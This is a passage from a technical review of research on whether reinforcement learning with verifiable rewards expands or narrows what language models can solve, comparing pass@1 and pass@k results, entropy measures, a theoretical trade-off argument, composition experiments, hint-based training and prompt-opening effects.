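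He tested them on 3,000 new problems. After 256 attempts at each, he made another 4,096 attempts per model at the 700 hardest and counted the rest as solved at larger $k$. With one attempt per problem, GRPO with groups of eight gained 23 percentage points over the starting model and fine-tuning gained 12. At large $k$, the order reversed:

| Training | First $k$ below starting model | Problems ahead or behind at $k=4{,}096$ | 95% band |
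|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weak KL penalty | 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, but the losses are small. At 4,096 attempts, the uncertainty band for each GRPO model's difference from the base model includes zero, and only the run with groups of eight has a crossover that passes Yang's strict statistical test.

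There is no clear trend as group size increases from 4 to 16, which counts somewhat against Zhou's explanation. If small groups missing rare successes were the main cause, larger groups should have helped. But this isn't a strong test, because even a group of 16 usually misses a solution with a 1% success probability.

The fine-tuning result shows that a model can become much more accurate on a single attempt without losing coverage. But fine-tuning used worked solutions, which may have contained steps the starting model rarely produced, while GRPO relied on solutions the model generated itself. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the extra information.

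### How many problems models gain and lose

Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted gains and losses for a wider range of models and tasks, including science, code, logic and factual questions. They made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at most mathematics problems and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others. OLMo was an exception, with 256 attempts and only mathematics. The table gives the number of questions each model solved at least once:

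| RL-trained model | Both models | Gained after training | Lost after training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally likely, so chance can't explain ProRL's 175 losses to 48 gains. Chance could explain Phi's 23 to 16, since a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The OLMo result is also inconclusive.

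The counts depend only on whether an answer passed, so some losses may be problems the base model had passed by guessing. An earlier version of ProRL lost 26 questions and gained 3 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

On a puzzle task called leg_counting, repetition flattened ProRL's pass@k curve. ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt, 30% with two, and still only 30% with 1,024. The starting model rose from 4% to 40% over the same range. Extra attempts barely helped ProRL because it either solved a question almost immediately or kept failing.

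The losses accumulate during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues followed a DAPO run that started from a distilled 1.5B model, and tested the model on olympiad problems with 256 attempts each. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

They also compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, starting both from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and using the same dataset. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt and fine-tuning solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. DAPO caused a net loss on four of six benchmarks and fine-tuning on none, which agrees with Yang's result on a smaller model.

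### Entropy collapse and concentrated answers

Researchers often explain lost coverage by entropy collapse, a sharp early fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Liu discusses an empirical law, originally from Cui and colleagues, that links average reward $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants for a given run. On this law, each gain in reward uses up entropy, and reward can't exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero. A developer might therefore hope to preserve coverage by keeping token entropy high.

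Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They measured token entropy and also answer entropy, which is high when 32 attempts at a problem give many different final answers and zero when they all agree. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy before / after | Token entropy before / after | Answer entropy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% / 65.4% | 0.44 / 0.52 | 1.30 / 0.66 |
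| DAPO-32B | 43.0% / 61.3% | 0.18 / 0.29 | 1.61 / 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% / 75.2% | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.50 |

For ProRL and DAPO-32B, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell by half or more. The models became less predictable from word to word but more likely to reach the same answer across attempts. This is possible because a model can change its wording and the order of its steps and still reach the same conclusion.

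When a problem has one correct answer, a model that gives it more often will usually have lower answer entropy. Lower entropy does harm when the model repeats a wrong answer, and an average over problems doesn't distinguish the two cases. Both probably occur in Yang's GRPO runs, which cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4, compared with 8.6 after fine-tuning.

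### The "no free lunch" theorem

Liu claims to settle the debate with a theorem. In his model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies that it shares across all problems. If it picks strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, then its success probability on the problem is

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\,q_{xj}$$

RLVR increases the weights of strategies that succeed often on average and, because the weights must add up to one, decreases the others. The central assumption is exclusive specialization, which means that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. When a strategy loses weight, the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only that strategy can solve, so every gain in pass@1 lowers the success probability on some problem.

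Suppose strategy A always solves 70% of problems, strategy B always solves the other 30%, and neither solves any of the other's problems. A model that picks A 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 54%. If training makes it pick A 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%. With two attempts, though, the original model scores 78% and the trained one 75%.

A loss on some problem doesn't necessarily produce a crossover. To get one, Liu also assumes that only strategies with below-average success, like B in the example, can solve the hardest problems. If a more successful strategy can also solve them, there may be no crossover.

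Liu's own counterexamples show how much depends on exclusivity. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something, as these success probabilities show:

| Problem | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is the best on one problem, but a model that starts out using strategy 1 60% of the time and strategy 2 40% of the time can switch entirely to strategy 3 without doing worse on any problem. Its success probability stays at 96% on the first problem, rises from 94% to 96% on the second, and doubles from 50% to 100% on the third. A good generalist strategy removes the trade-off, but Liu's theorem doesn't establish whether real language models have one.

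The theoretical model also assumes that training changes only how often the language model uses each strategy, not how well it carries one out. But an RLVR run that taught the language model to make fewer algebra mistakes would raise many of the $q_{xj}$ at once. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore follows partly from this assumption.

Liu checked the results on thousands of simulated cases but trained no language model. The single-author preprint's only evidence from real models is Zhou's published pass@k scores at five values of $k$, which Liu calls corroboration rather than proof. The theorem gives conditions under which losses are unavoidable, but whether RLVR on real models meets them is still an open question.

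### Can training keep coverage while raising pass@1?

One possible remedy is to reward the model for pass@k instead of pass@1. A small increase in a problem's success probability $p$ raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. With $k=8$, this multiplier is 7.5 at $p=0.01$ and 0.06 at $p=0.5$, whereas under the ordinary objective it is 1 for both problems. Training would therefore concentrate on rarely solved problems and do little to make the others reliable. The model would still need to sample a correct answer before training could reinforce it.

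Zhou instead protects rarely solved problems from sharpening. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight attempts from the unchanged base model. If at least one succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none does, the method skips the reward and applies only a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. About 70% of the training problems get this protection.

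Zhou reports these scores for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, averaged over three runs for the trained models:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Simpler changes also helped in single runs on a separate set of 3,000 problems. Plain GRPO scored 25.0% on pass@1 and 68.4% on pass@256. Stopping it after 300 of its 1,000 updates gave the same pass@1 and raised pass@256 to 70.2%. Training without the protected problems gave a pass@1 of 26.7% and a pass@256 of 70.5%. If these results hold up, much of the loss comes from training too long or on the wrong problems, and a developer could avoid it.

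There are reasons to doubt these figures. Zhou's scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for the base model and step 150 of their own run. The match holds on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, at 1 and at 256 attempts. Zhou describes a run of 1,000 updates and says that all the results are direct measurements, but two separate runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The counts of lost problems also conflict, with an average of 201 across all problems but 654 among the rarely solved ones alone. The method needs independent replication. The doubts also extend to Liu's theorem, because its only real-world example uses the same scores.

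AceReason-Nemotron-7B offers some independent evidence that RLVR can raise pass@1 without a net loss. On Yang's 1,060 competition problems, it led its distilled starting model by 5.3 percentage points with one attempt and stayed ahead at every $k$ up to 128. It lost 14 problems and gained 22. The larger counts by Wu, Xuan and colleagues are less favourable, with 56 questions lost and 28 gained. Most of those losses were outside mathematics (47 lost, 23 gained), and the 9 problems lost and 5 gained in mathematics are too few to show a real decline.

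## Evidence that training adds problems the base model could not solve

On Yang's benchmark, the RL-trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B solved 22 problems at least once that its starting model failed in all 128 attempts. Counts like this are weaker evidence than they seem that RLVR lets a model solve new problems, because 128 failures leave considerable doubt about whether the starting model could solve a problem.

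### What a run of failures shows

The rule of three, which put the 95% upper limit on a model's success probability at 2.3% after 128 failures, comes from setting the chance of $n$ straight failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 256 failures the limit is 1.2%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%.

A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail all 256 attempts 5% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, a score of 0 out of 256 is therefore compatible with a true pass@256 anywhere from 0 to 95%.

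When researchers collect the problems a base model failed and count how many the trained model solves, some of the apparent gains can come from chance. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems, and the base model has a 0.5% chance of solving each one on any given attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it will miss about 28 of them. With another 256 attempts at each of those 28, the same model will solve about 20 without any training.

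The success rate after training is more informative than whether the model succeeded at all. If a model goes from 0 correct attempts out of 256 to 50, its success probability has risen from at most about 1.2% to about 20%, a large increase whatever the exact starting value. Going from 0 to 1 is almost no evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model that succeeds once in 512 attempts is as likely to do so in the last 256 as in the first 256.

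A model can also fail for reasons other than weak reasoning. Yang tested a SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its lead over the base model grew from 26 percentage points with one attempt to 38 with 128. Yang attributes the lead to the base model's failure to finish 78% of its attempts within the token limit. If Yang is right, the trained model learned to stop in time, which is useful, but the lead isn't evidence that it learned new mathematics.

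### Longer training, and code instead of mathematics

According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL responded to the 2025 experiments by suggesting that earlier training runs had kept to a single field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after much longer training, but also some loss in pass@k.

ProRL did poorly on coverage in later tests by other researchers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted far more questions lost than gained, and Yang found a statistically supported crossover at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Long training did help on many hard problems, though. For each model pair he studied, Yang looked at problems that the starting model had solved exactly once and the RL-trained model could still solve. The median success rate on these rose by a factor of two to seven, depending on the pair. This overstates the average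 effect because it excludes problems the trained model could no longer solve, but going from 1 success in 128 attempts to 7 makes a model much more usable on that problem.

The best evidence from public models comes from coding problems. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained model had clearly higher pass@k on most versions. They repeated the test on the latest version with Skywork-OR1-7B, which other developers had trained from the same starting model, and it also kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts. When they split the problems by difficulty, the two models' pass@k converged on the easy ones, and the lead at large $k$ came entirely from the medium and hard ones.

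That is the pattern we'd expect if training had brought new problems within reach. It is also hard to explain by guessing.

Wen and colleagues found no such lead at large $k$ for Skywork's mathematics model. They suspect, but didn't test, that the distilled model had already learned most of the mathematical reasoning it could learn from rewards based only on final answers, while running programs against tests still gave it something new to adapt to. The code comparisons also start from a distilled model, so they don't show what RLVR can add to a base model.

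### Following problems that start at 0 out of 256

Comparing two finished models can't show when a problem becomes solvable or whether it stays that way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with eight attempts per problem, and tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of these. The table shows how many of the 265 the trained model solved when it got 256 attempts of its own:

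| Correct attempts out of 256 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 |

After the same 20 epochs, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR does enable the model to solve new problems, but that a falling pass@256 hides these gains because the losses outnumber them.

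The logic is right, but whether these gains are real is less clear. Chen, Zheng and colleagues provide a useful test for a single problem. If the success probability never changed, and the two batches contain $c$ correct attempts in total, the chance that all of them fall in the later batch is

$$\frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

If training made no difference on a problem, the chance that all the correct attempts would come from the trained model is 50% for one correct attempt, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. By this test, most of the 70 early gains are weak evidence, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Only three are significant at the 5% level, and a few such splits could occur by chance among hundreds of problems.

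We can also estimate how many of the 265 problems the base model would have solved in a second batch of 256 attempts. The expected number is the increase in its coverage between 256 and 512 attempts. Between 128 and 256 attempts, its published scores rose by 3.4 percentage points on OlympiadBench, 4.3 on Minerva and 10.1 on AIME 2025, or about 38 problems in all. If the next doubling adds a similar number, the base model would solve roughly 30 to 40 more problems without any training. The 38 gains after epoch 20 fall within that range. The 70 after epoch 2 are roughly twice as many, so training had probably made a difference by then.

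The estimate is rough, partly because the two sets of results don't quite match. The published base score on OlympiadBench is 78.5%, but the tracking counts imply about 71%. The published scores count a response as correct if any of its boxes contains the correct answer, so the tracking may have used a stricter rule. If so, some of the early gains could be problems where the base model had found the answer but put it in the wrong place. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of short RLVR runs to better answer formatting.

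The other evidence is that half of the 265 problems were solved at least once across the six evaluated checkpoints, and 68 were solved at two checkpoints in a row. Repeated successes show that the trained model can solve a problem, but not that the base model couldn't. A problem whose success probability stayed at 0.5% throughout training would show the same pattern if the base model had been unlucky. More attempts by the base model at the same 265 problems would help to separate the two explanations.

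### Learning when every attempt fails

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results are harder to attribute to sampling noise. They sampled eight attempts at each training problem, then updated the model only on problems with a chosen number of successes. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

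The model can learn from these groups of entirely wrong attempts because Chen, Zheng and colleagues don't use GRPO's relative scoring. Like Nie and colleagues, they score every failed attempt −1, so training shifts probability from the sampled wrong attempts to other possible attempts.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, various other wrong answers 9.9% of the time, and the correct answer 0.1% of the time. If training cuts the most common wrong answer to 60% and everything else grows in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.4%. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts goes from 23% to 64%. This improvement comes only from repeating the same wrong answer less often, without any information about which alternative is right, and it is possible only if the correct answer already had some probability.

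The base model could also have solved many of the problems in the no-success group with more attempts. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will fail all of eight attempts 98% of the time. Even if that chance is 99%, it will fail all eight 87% of the time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues make this point and warn against treating the group as truly unsolved problems.

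They based a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), on this finding. BBG gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The comparison below includes REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that updates on every problem. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
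|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the improvement in pass@1 and avoided the loss of coverage. But at 256 attempts, its net gain over the base model was only two problems on MATH-500, three on AIME 2025, and one or none on each of the other benchmarks. Because each method was run only once, this is poor evidence that the model gained any problems, though it is decent evidence that a developer can avoid losing them.

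### How better steps can make a new problem solvable

Training can bring a problem within reach, even if the model never solves it during training, by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.5^{10}$, or once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training on other problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that probability rises to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

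The effect is greater for longer problems:

| Steps | Chance of solving at 50% per step | Chance of solving at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% |

The base model's chance of solving the 20-step problem is too small for a pass@k experiment of the usual size to detect. After training, the model would solve it within eight attempts more often than not. A base model's pass@256 is therefore not an upper bound on what training can achieve, although Yue and colleagues treat it as a rough one.

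The same arithmetic shows why the order of problems matters. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, a group of 16 attempts at the ten-step problem contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so GRPO would learn almost nothing from it. Attempts at two-step problems succeed a quarter of the time and give a strong signal. Once training on those problems has raised per-step accuracy to 80%, a group of 16 attempts at the ten-step problem contains a success 84% of the time, and the model can learn from it directly.

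Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four algebraic structures, including ordinary integers and the moves of a Rubik's Cube, which they disguised so that models couldn't rely on anything remembered from pretraining. Each operation combined two elements according to the structure's rules. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps, using only single operations, 3,200 from each structure. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Because the training included no chains, any improvement on them had to come from better single operations or from some general benefit of the training.

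A problem counts as out of reach if its success probability is below about 2.3%, the upper limit implied by 128 failed attempts, and as solvable if that probability is at least 12.5%. Training moved some of the chained problems from the first category to the second, and sampling luck is unlikely to explain a jump that large. Multiplying the success rates of the individual operations also predicted success on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

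Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a model that misunderstands a rule will fail every step that uses it, and a model that checks its work can recover from a bad step. The lower correlations are consistent with sizable effects of this kind.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still call it sharpening, because the model could already perform each operation some of the time and training made it more reliable. Wang and colleagues largely agree about the single steps, but say that a new capability appears only at the level of the whole problem. Their worked example has five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, which gives a 0.24% chance of solving the whole problem. They class such a problem as out of reach, but a base model with that probability would have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues would count it as something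 the base model could already do.

Their experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't settle the dispute, because a base model may still be able to solve chains of five operations if it is sampled enough times. Chains of 20 would make the disagreement harder to sustain. Wang and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) had also argued that RLVR creates new skills by combining old ones.

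### How many successes a run needs to see

Composition explains how a model can improve on problems it never solves in training, but the model still has to succeed on some problems during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes are enough. They trained tiny language models from scratch on text puzzles, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They also calculated the probability of each action directly instead of estimating it from samples, which avoids the $3/n$ problem.

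In each puzzle, the player must get past an obstacle such as a locked chest. The familiar tool, a key, normally works four times in five. Occasionally the rules have changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. When the key fails, the cause could be bad luck or changed rules. If the rules change 5% of the time, switching tools is the better choice after two failures. The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed a switch at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions down to 1 in 23,000, and then trained the models with a form of GRPO that rewarded only winning.

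When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the pretraining games, 9 out of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Those 90 runs cut the model's small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because training kept rewarding the key. At frequencies in between, most runs learned to switch on either all of the test rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some.

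Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the outcome from the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. If $q_i$ is the base model's chance of a winning switch in one attempt at problem $i$, $N$ is the group size and $r$ is the number of times each problem appears, the expected number is

$$D = \sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

The chance of learning the switch was about 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

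Counting the groups that contain a success works better than counting successful attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 out of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 3 out of 10 with groups of 64 and 1 out of 10 with groups of 256. Larger groups meant fewer groups, so fewer contained a success. With groups of 256, showing each of the 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 out of 10 to all 10.

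Models can learn the "undiscoverable" switch with more training. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the 1-in-232 case with four and eight times as much training. The formula predicted that 15.1 of the 20 runs would learn the switch, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, it predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original amount of training to have an even chance of learning it. The length of training alone can therefore determine whether the same algorithm, applied to the same model, discovers something or only sharpens the model.

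The model also applied what it learned to cases where it had not succeeded during training. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the alternative tool from its successes on the other rules.

Training may pick up a rare technique if many problems share it, but it has almost no chance of picking up an equally rare solution to a single problem. In the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues, the model trained on 115,200 groups of eight attempts. Suppose it successfully uses a helpful technique once in 10,000 attempts at problems where the technique applies. If the technique applies to every training problem, about 92 groups should contain a success. If it applies to 1% of them, the expected number is about 0.9, and the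 run will probably miss it.

The figure of 35 isn't a reliable estimate for a large model, though. Changing the learning rate or optimizer moved the threshold by a factor of two to three, and a strong KL penalty raised it by about half. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the puzzles required learning only one new habit. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough to run the RL experiment.

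### Hints and partial credit

If successes are too rare to find by sampling, developers can supply outside help, such as hints. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied RLVR with and without hints in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. Their experiments at Scale AI covered more than 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and code, and models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

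Nath and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR improved models mainly in two ways. Models became more reliable on problems they could already solve with many attempts, which the researchers describe as compressing pass@k into pass@1. Models of all sizes also learned to solve some problems that they had not solved even at high $k$. They learned to solve these new problems mainly through what the researchers call self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. That fits the puzzle results, because success on some problems could teach a model skills that help with others. The earlier qualification about how much a run of failures can show also applies here, however many problems the benchmark contains.

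The Guide method adds a written hint to the prompt when every attempt at a problem has failed. The model still writes its own solution, but it succeeds more often with the hint, and training can reinforce those successes. Because there is no hint at test time, Guide trains the model to produce the same solution without one. It does this by adjusting the importance ratio, which corrects for sampling the solution with the hint while training the model to answer without it. On 7B and 32B models, Guide improved the average score across mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% over standard GRPO.

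Partial credit is another way around the same obstacle. Suppose the reward depends on the share of unit tests a program passes. If one attempt in a group passes three tests out of ten and the rest pass none, their rewards differ even though every program is wrong. GRPO can then reinforce the attempt that passed three tests, and later attempts may build on it until one passes every test.

Yue and colleagues could reply that neither method contradicts them. A hint contains information the model didn't produce, and partial credit gives wrong answers more reward the closer they are to being right. Both supply what sampling from the base model lacked, so success with them is compatible with the view that right-or-wrong rewards alone seldom enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. That reply is fair, but in making it they would concede that the limit comes from the training signal.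 A forecaster who expects developers to keep using only right-or-wrong rewards on unaided attempts should give much more weight to the base model's coverage than one who expects them to add hints, partial credit and easier practice problems.

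## What a rare correct answer is worth in practice

In a pass@k experiment, the researchers have the answer key, so they can find one correct attempt among a thousand. People without an answer key need another way to find it. A programmer with thorough unit tests can run every attempt and keep one that passes, and a mathematician can do the same with software that checks formal proofs. A student with a word problem has no such way to check the thousand answers.

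### Choosing an answer without a verifier

In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems. They then tried to choose an answer without the key, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score responses. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, even the selection method that improved most went only from choosing a correct answer for 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

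Majority voting levels off because the most common answer rarely changes after a hundred or so attempts. A reward model could do better by recognizing a correct answer that appears only once, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model being sampled solves a problem on 10% of attempts, 92% of the accepted attempts are correct. If it solves the problem on 1% of attempts, only half of the accepted ones are correct, and at 0.1%, only 9% are. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change these proportions.

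Newer sampling methods face the same difficulty. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that repeated attempts may consistently agree on a wrong answer, as they did for the RL-trained model that kept answering 89/125 instead of 179/250.

### What repeated attempts cost

With a perfect verifier, a user can stop at the first success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the user needs 100 attempts on average, but needs 299 for a 95% chance of at least one success, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. If the model can't solve the problem at all, every attempt uses compute without producing a correct answer.

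The attempts can be cheap. At the 2024 prices Brown and colleagues report, one attempt at a real software issue cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and $0.13 with GPT-4o, so 299 attempts would have cost about $2 and $39, respectively. Checking the answers can cost much more because of the time it takes. If a person needs two minutes per answer, finding the first success takes more than three hours on average.

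Training is expensive once but makes every later answer cheaper. If it costs as much as $T$ attempts and raises the success probability on a typical problem from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it pays for itself after

$$\frac{T}{1/p_0 - 1/p_1}$$

problems. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues made about 920,000 attempts. If a run of that size raised success probabilities from 1% to 50%, it would save 98 attempts per problem and pay for itself after about 9,400 problems, or somewhat more with the cost of the parameter updates. If it raised them from 20% to 60%, it would save only 3.3 attempts per problem and take about 276,000 problems. A company that answers thousands of questions a day could recover either cost, but a researcher with one hard theorem and a proof checker would do better to keep sampling.

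This comparison assumes a verifier. Without one, a user can't turn rare successes into reliable answers, however many attempts they sample, and the main benefit of training is that the first answer is more often right.

### Better first answers without reinforcement learning

Researchers have found several ways to improve a model's first answer without RL. If a small change that adds no mathematical knowledge makes a base model nearly as accurate as its RL-trained version, the base model probably already had most of the ability that training appeared to add. This argument is weaker if the researchers used an answer key to choose the change, because that is itself a kind of training.

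| Method | Information used to choose it | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the opening words | 30 problems without their answers | About 1.4 times the tokens for Olmo-3-7B |
| Sampling from a sharpened distribution | The model's own probabilities, with one setting chosen by comparing accuracy | About 9 times the tokens for short solutions |
| Random weight changes with voting | Training problems with known answers | Usually 50 answers |

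### Fixing the opening words

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, set the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line and the second was "Okay". This raised its score on MATH-500 from 42.2% to 77.9%, compared with 75.0% for the institute's RL-trained version.

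To find the opening, they took 30 MATH training problems without their answers and listed the 20 openings the model was most likely to use. They sampled 16 responses per problem with each opening, 9,600 in total, and chose the opening whose responses agreed most on the final answer. In a separate GRPO run, the model needed about 100 steps, or 51,200 responses, to match the accuracy that the opening gave it immediately. The search allowed longer responses, so the difference in tokens may be smaller than the difference in responses.

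On harder exams, the opening recovered only part of the gain from RL. These are the scores for Olmo-3-7B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | With opening, pass@1 | RL-trained, pass@1 | Base, pass@16 | With opening, pass@16 | RL-trained, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 93.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 67.7 |
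| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 57.1 |

On MATH-500, the opening nearly doubled accuracy with one attempt but barely changed it with 16, as we'd expect if the opening only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the AIME exams, the RL-trained model led by 7 to 12 points with one attempt and by 12 to 13 with 16. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the leads with 16 attempts are uncertain.

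The clearest evidence about what RL changed comes from an experiment in which either the base model or the GRPO-trained model wrote the opening of a solution and the other continued it. When the base model continued the GRPO-trained model's openings, it scored 77.7% on MATH-500, slightly more than the 75.1% the GRPO-trained model scored alone. When the GRPO-trained model continued the base model's openings, it scored only 43.7%. In this run, RL mostly taught the model how to begin. But the run lasted only 300 steps and trained only a small set of added parameters, so much longer runs may change more.

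Wang, Dravid and colleagues also tested why the opening works. In the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated a shortened version of that stage. When its answers opened with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. The word works because the model has learned to associate it with long, careful solutions. So Olmo could reason this way before RL, partly because its developers had already trained it on machine-generated reasoning.

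The method doesn't work for every model. None of the openings tested usefully improved Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without help, gained only 2 to 3 points.

Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," also improved its results with many attempts. On AIME 2024, this opening raised pass@1 from 10.1% to 30.0% and pass@16 from 37.9% to 61.5%, compared with 26.6% and 57.5% for the RL-trained version. A comparison at 16 attempts without the opening would have suggested that training greatly increased coverage, even though the base model did at least as well when the opening was added. A base model's pass@k curve therefore depends on how its responses begin as well as on what it can solve.

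### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

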